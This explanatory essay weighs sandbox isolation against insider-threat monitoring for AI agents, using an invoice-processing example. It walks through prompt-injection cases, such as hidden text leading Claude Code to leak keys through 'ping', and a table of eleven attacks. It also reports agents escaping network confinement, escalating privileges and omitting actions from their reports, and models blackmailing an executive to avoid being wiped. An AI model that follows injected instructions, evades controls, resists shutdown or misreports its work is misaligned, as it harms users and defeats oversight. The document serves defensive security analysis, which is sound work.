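# Should AI agents be governed like software processes or like human insiders?

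## What an AI agent is and the two ways of controlling it

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The tools are ordinary software, such as database queries, web searches, email clients and command lines. Companies and governments now give agents accounts, data and the power to act, and must decide how to keep them from doing harm. Security practice has two long-standing ways of dealing with an actor that might do damage. One is to treat the agent as an untrusted program and confine it. The other is to treat it much like an employee, giving it the access it needs to do the job and monitoring how it uses that access.

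### How an agent works

The definition follows *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025). Willison, a software developer, settled on it after collecting 211 definitions on Twitter. It is useful mainly because it describes how an agent works. A language model on its own only writes text; it cannot open a file or move money. The software around it, which developers call the harness or runtime, reads that text, carries out any action the text specifies, and returns the result to the model.

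Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe this cycle as an algorithm. It begins with an event, such as a message or a scheduled trigger. The runtime starts a list of messages, M, with the agent's standing instructions, any relevant notes from earlier sessions, descriptions of the available tools, and the request. It passes M to the model and appends the model's output, x, to the list. If x contains a tool call, the runtime runs the tool and appends the result, r, so the model's next input is the original M followed by x and r. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a set number of turns.

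Suppose an agent reconciles invoices for a medium-sized company. It can read the accounts mailbox and the ledger, and it can prepare payments in the banking software for someone in the finance team to release. A packaging supplier sends an invoice for £4,180. The model writes a request to search the ledger for a matching order, and the runtime runs the search and returns an order for £4,180 and a delivery note for the full quantity. The model then writes a request to prepare the payment, the runtime prepares it, and the model ends with a short message to the finance team. If the delivery note had been forty boxes short, the model might have flagged the invoice for a person instead, although no programmer wrote that branch. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the model chooses each step as it goes, and that two runs of one agent on the same task may take different paths.

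Every action in the loop passes through the runtime before it takes effect, so other software can block it there. Software can also screen inputs. A gateway can reject unknown senders, and a filter can look for suspicious instructions. But anything they let through, such as a stranger's invoice, joins the same list M as the company's own instructions, and the model reads it all as one stream.

A deployed agent also has access to credentials and stored information. Pirch and colleagues studied open-source agents that run on a user's own machine and found that they need keys for the model service, passwords for the user's accounts, local files and third-party plug-ins. The invoice agent would hold a mailbox login, a ledger account and an access token for the banking software. Its short-term memory is the list M, which lasts as long as the task. Long-term memory usually sits in text files that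 persist between sessions, with notes such as "this supplier bills in euros". A false or malicious note there can keep affecting the agent's behaviour long after the session that produced it.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI systems by how independently they act, from level 0, a single reply to a single request, to level 4, continuous planning and learning. The invoice agent belongs around level 3, where a system plans and acts with little oversight. The survey rates that level as high risk.

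### Isolation and the insider-threat programme

Under process isolation, engineers decide beforehand which memory, files and network connections a running program can reach, and the system blocks access to anything else. The approach developed on time-sharing computers, where many programs shared one machine. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines the related idea of confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. Most companies that deploy an agent are in a similar position, because they run somebody else's model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, applies isolation to agents. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, assuming nothing about how it will behave, and enforcing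 the rules in software outside it, for instance with a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code. The invoice agent would then be unable to reach the payroll or release money, regardless of why the model tried to.

An insider-threat programme is an organisation's combined monitoring, access review, reporting and response for harm done by insiders. It assumes that some people must have access for work to get done. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in *Defining Insider Threats*, counts as an insider any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses "insider" more narrowly, for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and notes that the definition works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". CISA's wider definition is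 more useful for choosing controls because it covers employees whose honesty nobody has yet had reason to doubt.

Willison dislikes thinking of agents as staff. He argues that a person can answer for an action and learn from it, whereas putting an agent on a performance improvement plan makes no sense. He is right about the plan, but the insider tradition doesn't depend on thinking of agents as staff. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum mainly from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reduces insider risk to two elements, neither of which requires a human: authorised access, and an action that does damage, whether or not anyone intended it.

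Both traditions rely on least privilege, the rule that a person or program should have only the access its task needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states the rule for components, users and processes, and CISA's *Insider Threat 101 Fact Sheet* (2024) describes successful insider-threat programmes as ones that "limit or monitor access". So an isolation engineer and an insider-threat analyst would both keep the invoice agent out of the payroll, but they would disagree about how to control payments. The engineer would want limits that hold whatever the model writes, such as allowing payments only to accounts already on the supplier list and only up to a fixed sum. The analyst would object that suppliers do change banks and large invoices do arrive, so these limits would block some legitimate work. She would let the agent prepare those payments too, with an alert on every new account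 and a person to look into it, although harm could then happen before anybody notices.

Most organisations can use both. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national agencies, recommends strict least privilege and continuous monitoring together. The dispute is over which to rely on more once the agent has its access.

### Four kinds of harm

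The answer depends on what goes wrong. Martin and Mercer sort human and artificial insiders by several characteristics, including how deliberate the harmful act is, how much an outsider directs it, and how much access the insider legitimately has. These three are enough to distinguish four kinds of harm, which the table shows for the invoice agent and for a clerk doing the same job.

| Kind of harm | What defines it | The clerk | The invoice agent |
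|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary breach | The actor reaches something it was never granted | Opens the payroll with a colleague's password | Gets round a network block and copies files from another department's server |
| Misuse within access | The actor does harm with permissions it legitimately holds, on purpose or in pursuit of a wrong goal | Prepares payments to a firm she secretly owns | Pursues a low count of unmatched invoices by pairing doubtful ones with any order of similar size |
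| Honest error | The actor does harm by mistake, with permissions it legitimately holds | Swaps two digits of an account number | Takes a credit note for an invoice and prepares a payment |
| Hijacked actor | An outsider steers the actor into using its own permissions for the outsider | Pays a fraudster after a forged email gives "new" bank details | Prepares the same payment because text hidden in an attachment tells it to |

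Both humans and software breach boundaries. Martin and Mercer note that human insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. In a large breach by AI agents in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

People and agents can also do harm within the access they were given, which takes no special ingenuity. Pistillo and colleagues cite Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, who had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network and denied the city administrative control over parts of it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that is tasked with maximising a system's uptime and disables security updates because they force a reboot.

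That agent meant no harm in any ordinary sense, so we need a way to tell its act from an honest error. With people, the difference is intent. Martin and Mercer have to broaden that word for a model, where it may refer to the design, the instructions, or behaviour that nobody put into either. A more practical test is whether the harmful step served the goal the agent was pursuing. Disabling the updates did keep the system up, so by this test it was not an error. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent requested a data file, received a web page instead, parsed the page as a table, and reported meaningless findings as results. That step failed to serve the agent's goal, so it counts as an error. Some cases will still be hard to classify, and an organisation may learn which kind it had only after an investigation.

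Attackers usually hijack an agent by prompt injection. They hide instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Pirch and colleagues compare this to phishing, in which a deceived user installs the attacker's code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The attacker placed an instruction in a code file for the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and then run "ping", a command for testing network connections, on an address that contained the keys. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had exempted "ping".

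That attack did not defeat any password, and the agent did nothing its settings forbade. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware-based protection for agents, notes that a malicious document can redirect everything an agent does without interfering with any authentication check. Audit logs can also mislead. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker gains control of a procurement agent through a minor tool in its workflow and approves payments under the agent's identity, and the log looks normal.

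Only a boundary breach violates the access settings. The other three kinds of harm consist of actions the settings allow, so access controls alone may reduce these harms but cannot distinguish them from ordinary work.

### What changes when the actor pursues a goal

When an ordinary program cannot find a file, it stops or does whatever its programmer wrote for that case. An agent has a goal and a model that can propose another way to reach it, and this ability is usually what the customer is paying for.

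Jha and colleagues ran agents built on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic in test environments that simulated everyday faults: a missing file, a page not found, a refused permission or a rate limit. No attacker was involved. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with a fault (64.85%), the agent took at least one action graded medium or high in severity, such as scanning unrelated files, emailing strangers or raising its own privileges. The agents' final reports omitted about half of these actions. In 406 successful runs without a fault, the same grading found one action of medium severity and none of high severity, so the behaviour was triggered by the faults rather than the tasks. The 65% rate applies to runs that meet a fault, not to all runs in daily use. The researchers also gave several of the agents full control of the machine, and the same attempts might have had less effect under tighter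 permissions.

In one run, the agent lacked permission to read a file that the user wanted, so it searched the machine for another route. It found a log of administrator commands and learned from it that its own account could run such commands too. It then printed the system's environment settings, which contained both the secret value from the file and the researchers' OpenAI key, and returned the secret without opening the file. Under the sorting above, this is misuse within access because the account had the right to run administrator commands, even though someone had carelessly left that right in place.

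More capable models may behave unsafely more often. Five of the thirteen types of unsafe behaviour grew steadily more common from weaker to stronger OpenAI models, though Jha and colleagues had too few runs on other companies' models to tell whether the pattern is general. Halting an agent after a set number of steps would prevent some of this behaviour, but in their preliminary analysis it also prevented a great deal of useful work. Training may also encourage such behaviour. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's investigation of the July incident found a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment.

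Suppose the ledger times out while the invoice agent is working. A script would log the fault and wait for someone to fix it. The agent may search the mailbox for last month's ledger export, which is sensible and within its permissions, and find an email in which an administrator sent a colleague the password to the ledger server. The company allowed the agent to read that email but never meant to give it the access that the password provides.

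## The case for treating agents as untrusted software processes

The company could tell the invoice agent never to use a password it finds in an email. An isolation engineer would still want to keep the agent from reaching the ledger server, and two papers from May 2026 support her position. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted. In the other paper, Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent should stay secure even after an attacker has gained control of its model, just as an operating system should stay secure whatever its users do.

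Developers train models to ignore hidden instructions, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that such defences can stop many attacks. It objects to relying on them alone, because persistent attackers have kept finding ways round them, first in image recognition and then in language models. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report by many of the same researchers, describes a hypothetical check that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time. An attacker can exploit the remaining 1% by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

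### How an operating system confines a program

A process is a running program together with the memory and other resources that the operating system has given it. Whenever the program uses a memory address, the processor looks it up in a table that only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can change. If the table has no entry for another program's memory, the program has no way to refer to that memory. To open a file, send data over a network or start another program, it has to make a system call, a request that the kernel checks and then either carries out or answers with an error. On Unix-like systems, as Pirch and colleagues point out, almost every attempt to read stored data goes through the same system call, so the kernel can check these attempts in one place.

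The kernel here acts as a reference monitor, the trusted component that checks every request against a policy before it takes effect. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies James Anderson's criteria for such a monitor, which date from the 1970s, to agents. No request may bypass the monitor, the programs it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be small and simple enough to verify. The first criterion corresponds to the principle of complete mediation. The "trusted computing base" is everything that must work correctly for the policy to hold, including the kernel, the monitor and the policy itself. Engineers try to keep it small because any part may contain a flaw.

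A rule in an agent's instructions meets none of Anderson's criteria. The model may not follow it, hostile text in the same input can override it, and nobody can prove in advance what a neural network will do with it. Moving the check outside the model helps only on the routes it covers. Li and colleagues tested three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that the access checks were built into individual tools, so when the file tool blocked an agent from writing a file, the agent could write it through the command line.

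A sandbox puts the checks underneath all the tools. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes one for Linux. The engineer lists the folders that a command may read or write and the network addresses it may contact, and everything else is blocked. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, lecture slides on Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, gives the general rule of basing access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion". In Sandlock, the kernel enforces any rule that can be settled in advance, such as which folders are readable. A supervisor process outside the sandbox decides the cases that depend on what the program requests as it runs. For example, when the program tries to connect to a server, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and opens the connection itself, so the program cannot switch addresses after the check.

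Even a correct list of addresses may be too coarse, because an agent that is allowed to contact a large online service can also reach an attacker's page on that service at the same address. Sandlock can therefore also check the host, path and type of a web request. For encrypted traffic, the program inside the sandbox must first accept a certificate that lets Sandlock read the request.

Containers and virtual machines isolate groups of programs to different degrees. A container gives its programs a restricted view of the files, network and other processes on a machine, but they still use the machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let them escape. A virtual machine runs a separate kernel on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that simulates the hardware.

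Speed matters too, because a programming agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Wang and Zheng report start-up times of roughly 300 milliseconds for a Docker container, 100 for Firecracker (a slimmed-down virtual machine) and 6 for Sandlock. But Sandlock, like a container, relies on the host's kernel, and its threat model excludes kernel flaws. The invoice agent might start only once per invoice, so a tenth of a second's delay would hardly matter and the company could choose the virtual machine.

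### Confinement and the confused deputy

The idea of running a useful program without trusting it is more than fifty years old. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. Even if the system blocks all unauthorised access, the program can still harm the customer by doing the job badly or by passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, though the customer would at least have the wrong output as evidence. A leak usually leaves no sign, and he called the task of preventing leaks the confinement problem.

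His simplest solution was total isolation, in which a confined program can't call any other program. He thought this impractical, because even an ordinary request to the operating system can carry information out. His second rule was that any program a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. OpenAI broke this rule in July 2026, when a shared package service could make internet requests for confined agents.

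Lampson also showed how data can escape through channels meant for something else. A program could encode a customer's secrets in the amount it bills, which the program's owner will see. The invoice agent has a similar channel in the payment reference, which appears on the supplier's bank statement. Lampson's remedy was to let the customer decide what goes into such a channel. The company could do this by having its own software put the invoice number in the payment reference.

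Another old case is closer to prompt injection. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler had permission to write in its home directory so that it could store usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

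No single check had failed. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the company and the user, with no way to state which one it was using for a given file. An agent has the same problem when it prepares a payment to an account number in a stranger's email. The stranger chooses the account, and the agent uses the company's authority to pay it.

Hardy's solution was capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder may use the object they name. The compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file, and each user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no ticket for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it. Unix programs already use something similar for open files. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides named after Hardy's paper, describes a launcher that opens the debugging file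 itself and passes the compiler only a numbered handle. The compiler can write to that file but can't reach another by guessing a number. Likewise, the invoice agent could receive a handle for each approved supplier and have no way to enter an account number.

### Following data after access

Access controls determine whether an agent may read the payroll and whether it may send email, but they do not stop an agent with both permissions from emailing the payroll to a stranger. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling each piece of data with its source, keeping the labels attached as programs process the data, and checking them before the data leaves the system.

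Under the basic rule, an output that draws on inputs with label sets L₁ to Lₙ gets the union of those sets as its own label set, L = L₁ ∪ … ∪ Lₙ. The monitor lets the output go to destination d only if L ⊆ A(d), where A(d) is the set of labels that the policy accepts there. For example, a summary drawn from the payroll and the product catalogue carries both labels. If the policy accepts only "catalogue" for outgoing email, the monitor blocks the summary.

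The same rule works in the other direction, to protect decisions from untrustworthy data. The company can require that bank account numbers come only from the supplier list, so that an email from outside cannot supply one.

Language models make this much harder because any part of a model's input can affect any part of its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries every label in the input. After the invoice agent has processed a morning's emails and ledger entries, nearly everything it writes would carry nearly every label. The monitor would then have to block most of the agent's work or allow so many exceptions that the labels became useless.

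Designers can avoid some of the mixing by dividing the task. Sandlock lets one stage read untrusted documents without network access while another uses the network but never sees the documents. In CaMeL, a research design that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, the agent first writes a program for the task, so ordinary security software has separate steps and values to check. A person can also authorise an exception by approving the release of a particular secret or vouching for a particular piece of outside data. Nobody has fully solved the old problem of how to grant such exceptions safely.

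### One payment and a written policy

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose that every agent start with a manifest, a structured statement of what it may read, where it may write, which network addresses it may use and which actions need a person's consent. The system creates interfaces only for what the manifest lists. A gateway outside the agent's environment holds the passwords and keys, and carries out the actions that the system has authorised. This is a design proposal, but its main elements would suit the invoice agent well. A short policy might read:

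1. The agent may read the accounts mailbox, the ledger and the supplier list, and may send messages to the finance team.
2. It may prepare a payment of up to £10,000 to a listed supplier, at the bank account on the list, against an unpaid order from that supplier for the same amount.
3. A payment above £10,000, or to any other account, goes to a person in finance before it reaches the banking software.
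4. Only a person may add or change a bank account number.
5. The gateway refuses everything else.

The packaging supplier's invoice for £4,180 arrives. The agent runs in a virtual machine that can connect only to the gateway, and it has no access token for the bank. The model finds the matching order and writes a request to pay the supplier £4,180 for it. The gateway looks up the supplier, takes the account number from the list, and checks that the order is unpaid, that the amounts match, and that the payment is within the limit. It then adds the token and the payment reference and prepares the payment, which somebody in finance releases as usual. The model chose the supplier and the order, but no text it read could have changed where the money goes.

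A week later, an email that seems to come from the same supplier gives a new bank account. The model sends the gateway a request to pay the next invoice into that account. Rule 3 applies, so the gateway holds the request and sends it to a member of the finance team along with the email and the old account number. She rings the supplier on a number the company already has. If the change is real, she updates the list herself, and the agent can then use the new account.

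Then an attachment arrives with hidden text that tells the agent to email the whole supplier list to an outside address. If the model complies, the gateway blocks the email because no rule allows messages to anyone outside the finance team. It would also block any attempt to release a payment, or to log in to the ledger server with the administrator's password from that old email.

The policy still lets some bad payments through. Suppose the supplier has an unpaid order for £2,300 and sends a doubtful invoice for the same sum. If the model matches the invoice to the order to keep its count of unmatched invoices low, every condition in rule 2 holds and the gateway prepares the payment. The model is then an example of Lampson's program that does its job badly. The company could add a rule requiring a delivery note, which would catch this case but might delay payments to some honest suppliers.

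A fixed policy suits the invoice agent because its work is repetitive. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. A follow-up request to summarize the issue requires a different policy, and good policies are harder to write for more open-ended tasks.

### How closely agents resemble operating systems

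Pirch and colleagues match eight parts of an agent to parts of an operating system. The first two columns below show their mapping. The third shows where each match is imperfect, and also draws on Li and colleagues.

| Part of an agent | Operating-system counterpart | Where the match strains |
|---|---|---|
| Model | User | It may take orders from any text it reads |
| Runtime | Kernel | It often has no more privilege than the tools it should control |
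| Tools | System calls | Add-ons can replace them, and the command line offers a way round them |
| Skills (add-on instructions) | Programs | A skill describes a job, and the model decides which tools to use |
| Model's context | Memory | Results from every tool share one space |
| Files | Storage | The agent's notes can act as instructions in later sessions |
| Gateway | Network | Incoming messages can start the agent working |
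| Timed triggers | Scheduler | Once started, the model picks each next step from what it has read |

The shared context is probably the most serious mismatch. A processor can mark a region of memory as data so that nothing in it runs as instructions, but a model has no equivalent for its single stream of text. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hidden instruction inside a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls. An operating-system boundary therefore won't prevent an agent from being fooled, but it does limit what the agent can do afterwards.

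Li and colleagues offer one version of the comparison, in which the model is the processor and the runtime around it is the operating system. They took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for each in current agents. They judged that 11 were present in essentially the same form and that 65, mostly protections, were missing. They based many of these verdicts on documentation and reasoning about design. Their experiments covered 25 of the mechanisms and changed two verdicts, both from "missing" to present but poorly enforced.

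Some operating-system defences depend on features that agents lack. A kernel writes the official record of what programs do, whereas many agents can alter their own logs. When the three programming agents in the experiments resumed a saved session, all of them accepted a forged entry as a message from the user. They also accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs that tested this, which matters for a rule such as "no payments before the first of the month". Plausible fixes include a log that only the runtime can write and a clock outside the model's control, but someone would have to build them into the agent.

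### What attacks on existing agents reveal

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks that security researchers had demonstrated on real products and compares each with five principles. Two are least privilege and complete mediation. The third, tamper resistance, means that nobody can alter the trusted computing base. The fourth, secure information flow, means that sensitive data cannot reach places the policy forbids. The fifth, the human weak link, means that designers should allow for people who approve the wrong thing or configure a system badly. All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, so the table lists only the other principles.

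| Attack | What happened | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | A message with a hidden prompt made Copilot conceal private data in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | A web page led this programming agent to put its files online | Least privilege |
| Devin, secret leaks | A planted prompt made it send out secrets with its ordinary tools | Least privilege |
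| ChatGPT memory | A document or website planted a lasting instruction to send later conversations to an attacker | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | A programming agent changed its own settings to allow an attacker's commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file caused a script to run in the victim's browser and steal a login token | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained control codes that took effect in the user's terminal | Complete mediation |
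| ChatGPT Operator | A web page led a browsing agent to copy personal details into an attacker's form | Human weak link |
| Cursor | A malicious support ticket made a code editor leak secrets | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Hidden text in a file sent out secret keys through "ping" | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page persuaded an agent to paste a hostile command into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

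The paper's individual case descriptions add least privilege for the ChatGPT memory attack, and complete mediation and tamper resistance for Cursor.

Six of the eleven attacks in the table relied on an agent having more access than it needed, and tighter permissions would have blocked or limited them. Amp, for example, should never have been able to edit the file that listed its permitted commands. The result for information flow complicates the case for isolation. If data went where it should not in every attack, file and network restrictions may not be enough. Information-flow control addresses the problem directly, but it is the control that works least well with language models.

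These cases are also limited evidence. The researchers analysed past attacks and argued that better design could have stopped them, which is easier than building an agent that resists the next one. In all eleven cases, an outsider hijacked the agent. It is reasonable to think the same boundaries would handle an agent's own errors or misuse, but these cases don't test that.

Pirch and colleagues tested the defences of four open-source agents of the user-run kind that OpenClaw made popular. They used mostly default settings, tried sixteen attacks up to three times each, and checked from the operating system's kernel whether the forbidden action took place. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, failed against all sixteen. NemoClaw, which puts OpenClaw inside a locked-down container with a network filter, failed against eleven. IronClaw and Nanobot each failed against seven, although some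 of the attacks did not apply to them.

The comparison between OpenClaw and NemoClaw is the most useful result here, because NemoClaw is much the same agent with a sandbox added. The sandbox stopped attacks that rewrote the agent's code, collected stored passwords or fetched arbitrary web pages. It did little to prevent harm the agent could do from inside it. On all four agents, one user could obtain another user's private data, and an attacker could make the agent send messages to strangers. None of the four kept one tool's results separate from the next tool's.

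A better model also helped. The main tests used an open-weight model from Qwen. When the researchers ran OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 instead, only five of the sixteen attacks worked. However, they had limited money for adapting their prompts, and a determined attacker might have done better. On IronClaw, six of the seven successful attacks still worked with GPT-5.5. The improvement on OpenClaw is important, but a company could not know beforehand which requests the model would refuse.

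### Why the cause of the harm need not matter

The gateway held the payment to a new bank account without having to find out whether a fraudster had written the email, the supplier had really changed banks, or the model had misread a digit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues more generally that a security rule should apply whether a forbidden action comes from an outsider's manipulation, a mistake or a model with the wrong goals. Such a rule requires no theory of the agent's motives or record of its normal behaviour, and it works the first time an agent tries something harmful.

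Written rules also let the company explain a refusal by pointing to the rule behind it, and check the rules and the software that enforces them before anything goes wrong. If the company lowers the payment limit from £10,000 to £5,000, and the gateway keeps working correctly, every payment that the old rule blocked stays blocked. A developer who retrains a model to be more careful can't be sure of this, because the new model may carry out some requests that the old one refused.

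The paper states that the guarantee is conditional. The trusted computing base has to work correctly even if the model attacks it, and every relevant action has to pass through the monitor. The policy also has to express what the organisation wants, which enforcement cannot ensure.

When these conditions hold, isolation prevents boundary breaches, but an agent can still cause the other three kinds of harm, up to the limits the policy sets. Under the five rules above, an agent that matches invoices to the wrong orders can still prepare payments of up to £10,000 each, and the gateway will stop it only when the suppliers have no unpaid orders left.

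## The case for treating agents as insiders

An auditor could not tell from the agent's access settings why it kept making those mismatched payments. She would have to review its work over days or weeks. Employers have long had the same difficulty with staff. A purchasing manager needs the power to buy things, and it is hard to write rules that let her do the job but stop her from favouring her brother's firm, so her employer gives her that power and checks how she uses it. On the insider view, organisations should manage agents in much the same way.

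### Authorised access without malice

Pistillo and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in their June 2026 memorandum on AI models in US government agencies and contractors. They start from definitions already in force. The US government's 2012 *National Insider Threat Policy* defines the threat as an insider using authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the country's security. An official who emails a secret file to the wrong address could qualify. Because the definition does not require malice, Pistillo and colleagues need to show only that a model has access and could cause harm, not that it has intentions.

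Some AI systems already have the kind of access that insiders have. Models now run on classified networks at the US Department of War, and more than 1.3 million people have used the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil. Staff can use the platform to build agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Pistillo and colleagues add that access can include a "special understanding" of an organisation. For example, a model that scans an agency's systems for weaknesses learns where they are.

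The evidence that agents will misuse this access comes mostly from research settings, where models have leaked information, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and lied about what they had done. The memorandum matches these behaviours to categories that insider-threat staff already use. A model that secretly sends classified files to a journalist would have caused a "leak", and one that exposes them by mistake would have caused a "spill". Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model which misbehaves in a controlled test may not do so at work, but they think the tests still justify preparing for that possibility.

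Pistillo and colleagues also identify a gap in coverage, because the 2012 policy defines an insider as "any person" with authorised access and most of the related US rules use similar language. An agency may therefore have to vet the employee who runs an agent but not the agent itself. They suggest that agents might therefore pose a greater risk than employees, who are already monitored under an existing programme.

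The gap is probably wider in some parts of a programme than in others. Ordinary logging tools record what an account does, whether a person or a program is using it, but nothing automatically creates the equivalent of a background check or personnel file for an agent. So an agency could have a complete record of an agent's actions and nobody assigned to read it.

CISA revised its voluntary guide to insider threats in September 2026, three months after the memorandum. The new material covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that it omits the risk from AI systems that themselves have access.

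Some company security chiefs agree with Apollo. *AI agents are the new insider threat* (Rasmussen, 2026) reports the views of Mrityunjay Gautam, who runs security at Instacart, a grocery-delivery company. Security teams often assess a program from its bill of materials, a list of its components. Gautam objects that an agent also connects to a company's data and takes actions on a user's behalf, so he would treat agents as "thinking entities". One can accept his objection without calling agents thinking entities, because the company could not predict from a full list of the invoice agent's components which order the agent will match to the next invoice.

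Rex Booth of SailPoint and Morey Haber of BeyondTrust also count AI agents as insiders, in statements collected in *Security Experts Discuss CISA's Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026). Booth says that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account. Both companies sell software for managing accounts and access, as does Okta, which published the interview with Gautam, so their views help describe the problem but are weak evidence that the remedies work.

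The memorandum calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. That is a reasonable description of the damage, since a leaked file does the same harm whoever sent it. But similar damage doesn't mean that controls designed for people will work on agents, and the memorandum offers little evidence that they will.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known evidence that an agent can turn against its own organisation comes from an experiment Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers placed models in fictional companies, gave them access to company email and assigned them a goal. In one scenario, the agent learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle was about to have it wiped, and that he was having an affair. Nobody had hijacked the agent or told it to do harm, and the researchers tested whether it would use the affair to stop him.

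The researchers tested 16 models from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Fortune (2025) reported that the models normally refused harmful requests but sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when they could not reach their goals ethically. VentureBeat gives blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading models when the test combined a conflict over goals with a threat to the model. When the researchers removed both, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

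Some models also described their own actions as wrong in their written reasoning. Grok 3 Beta, from xAI, called the blackmail unethical, then justified it by citing the threat and the lack of time. The blackmail served the agent's goal, so it was not an honest error. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that agentic misalignment means models "independently choose harmful actions to achieve their goals".

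Anthropic stressed that it had designed the tests to limit the models' choices. An employee in the same position could talk to a colleague or accept the decision. The percentages therefore measure how often models chose blackmail when they had few other ways to reach their goals, not how often agents in real offices would do it. The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and most companies will have moved on to newer ones.

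Jha and colleagues found that agents behaved unsafely after everyday faults. This partly answers the objection that scenarios like Anthropic's are contrived, because any deployed agent will encounter such faults. However, their experiment did not repeat Anthropic's, and the unsafe behaviour was usually much less dramatic than blackmail.

The blackmail scenario is also hard to prevent through isolation, because the agent needed only to read and send email. The five-rule policy for the invoice agent would allow the same thing if the executive worked in finance, since the agent may read the accounts mailbox and send messages to the finance team. Details of an affair should not be in the accounts mailbox, but a general office assistant may need to read everything its user reads.

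### Vetting, monitoring and a second approver

President Obama's *Executive Order 13587* (2011) told every US agency that uses classified networks to appoint a senior official and run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. His *Presidential Memorandum* (2012) set minimum standards for these programmes, which the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) lists as 26 requirements. The standards apply to agencies that handle classified information, so a company that uses an AI agent to process invoices can borrow the structure without adopting every requirement.

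A programme starts with vetting. Under the U.S. government standards, programme staff can draw on an employee's background investigation, foreign travel and contacts, and financial disclosures, and the evaluation continues after she is hired. For a model, Pistillo and colleagues propose adversarial testing in conditions that resemble its real work. The company could run the invoice agent on a copy of its systems and plant traps: a duplicate invoice, a forged change of bank account, a ledger that times out while there is a password in the mailbox.

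The company can also repeat these tests far more often than it could interview a clerk. Suppose the agent completes 300 independent test cases without a harmful action. If its true rate of harmful actions were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the company could be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But at 2,000 invoices a month, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 20 harmful actions a month. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. When the developer releases a new version of the model, the company should run the tests again, much as it would vet a new applicant.

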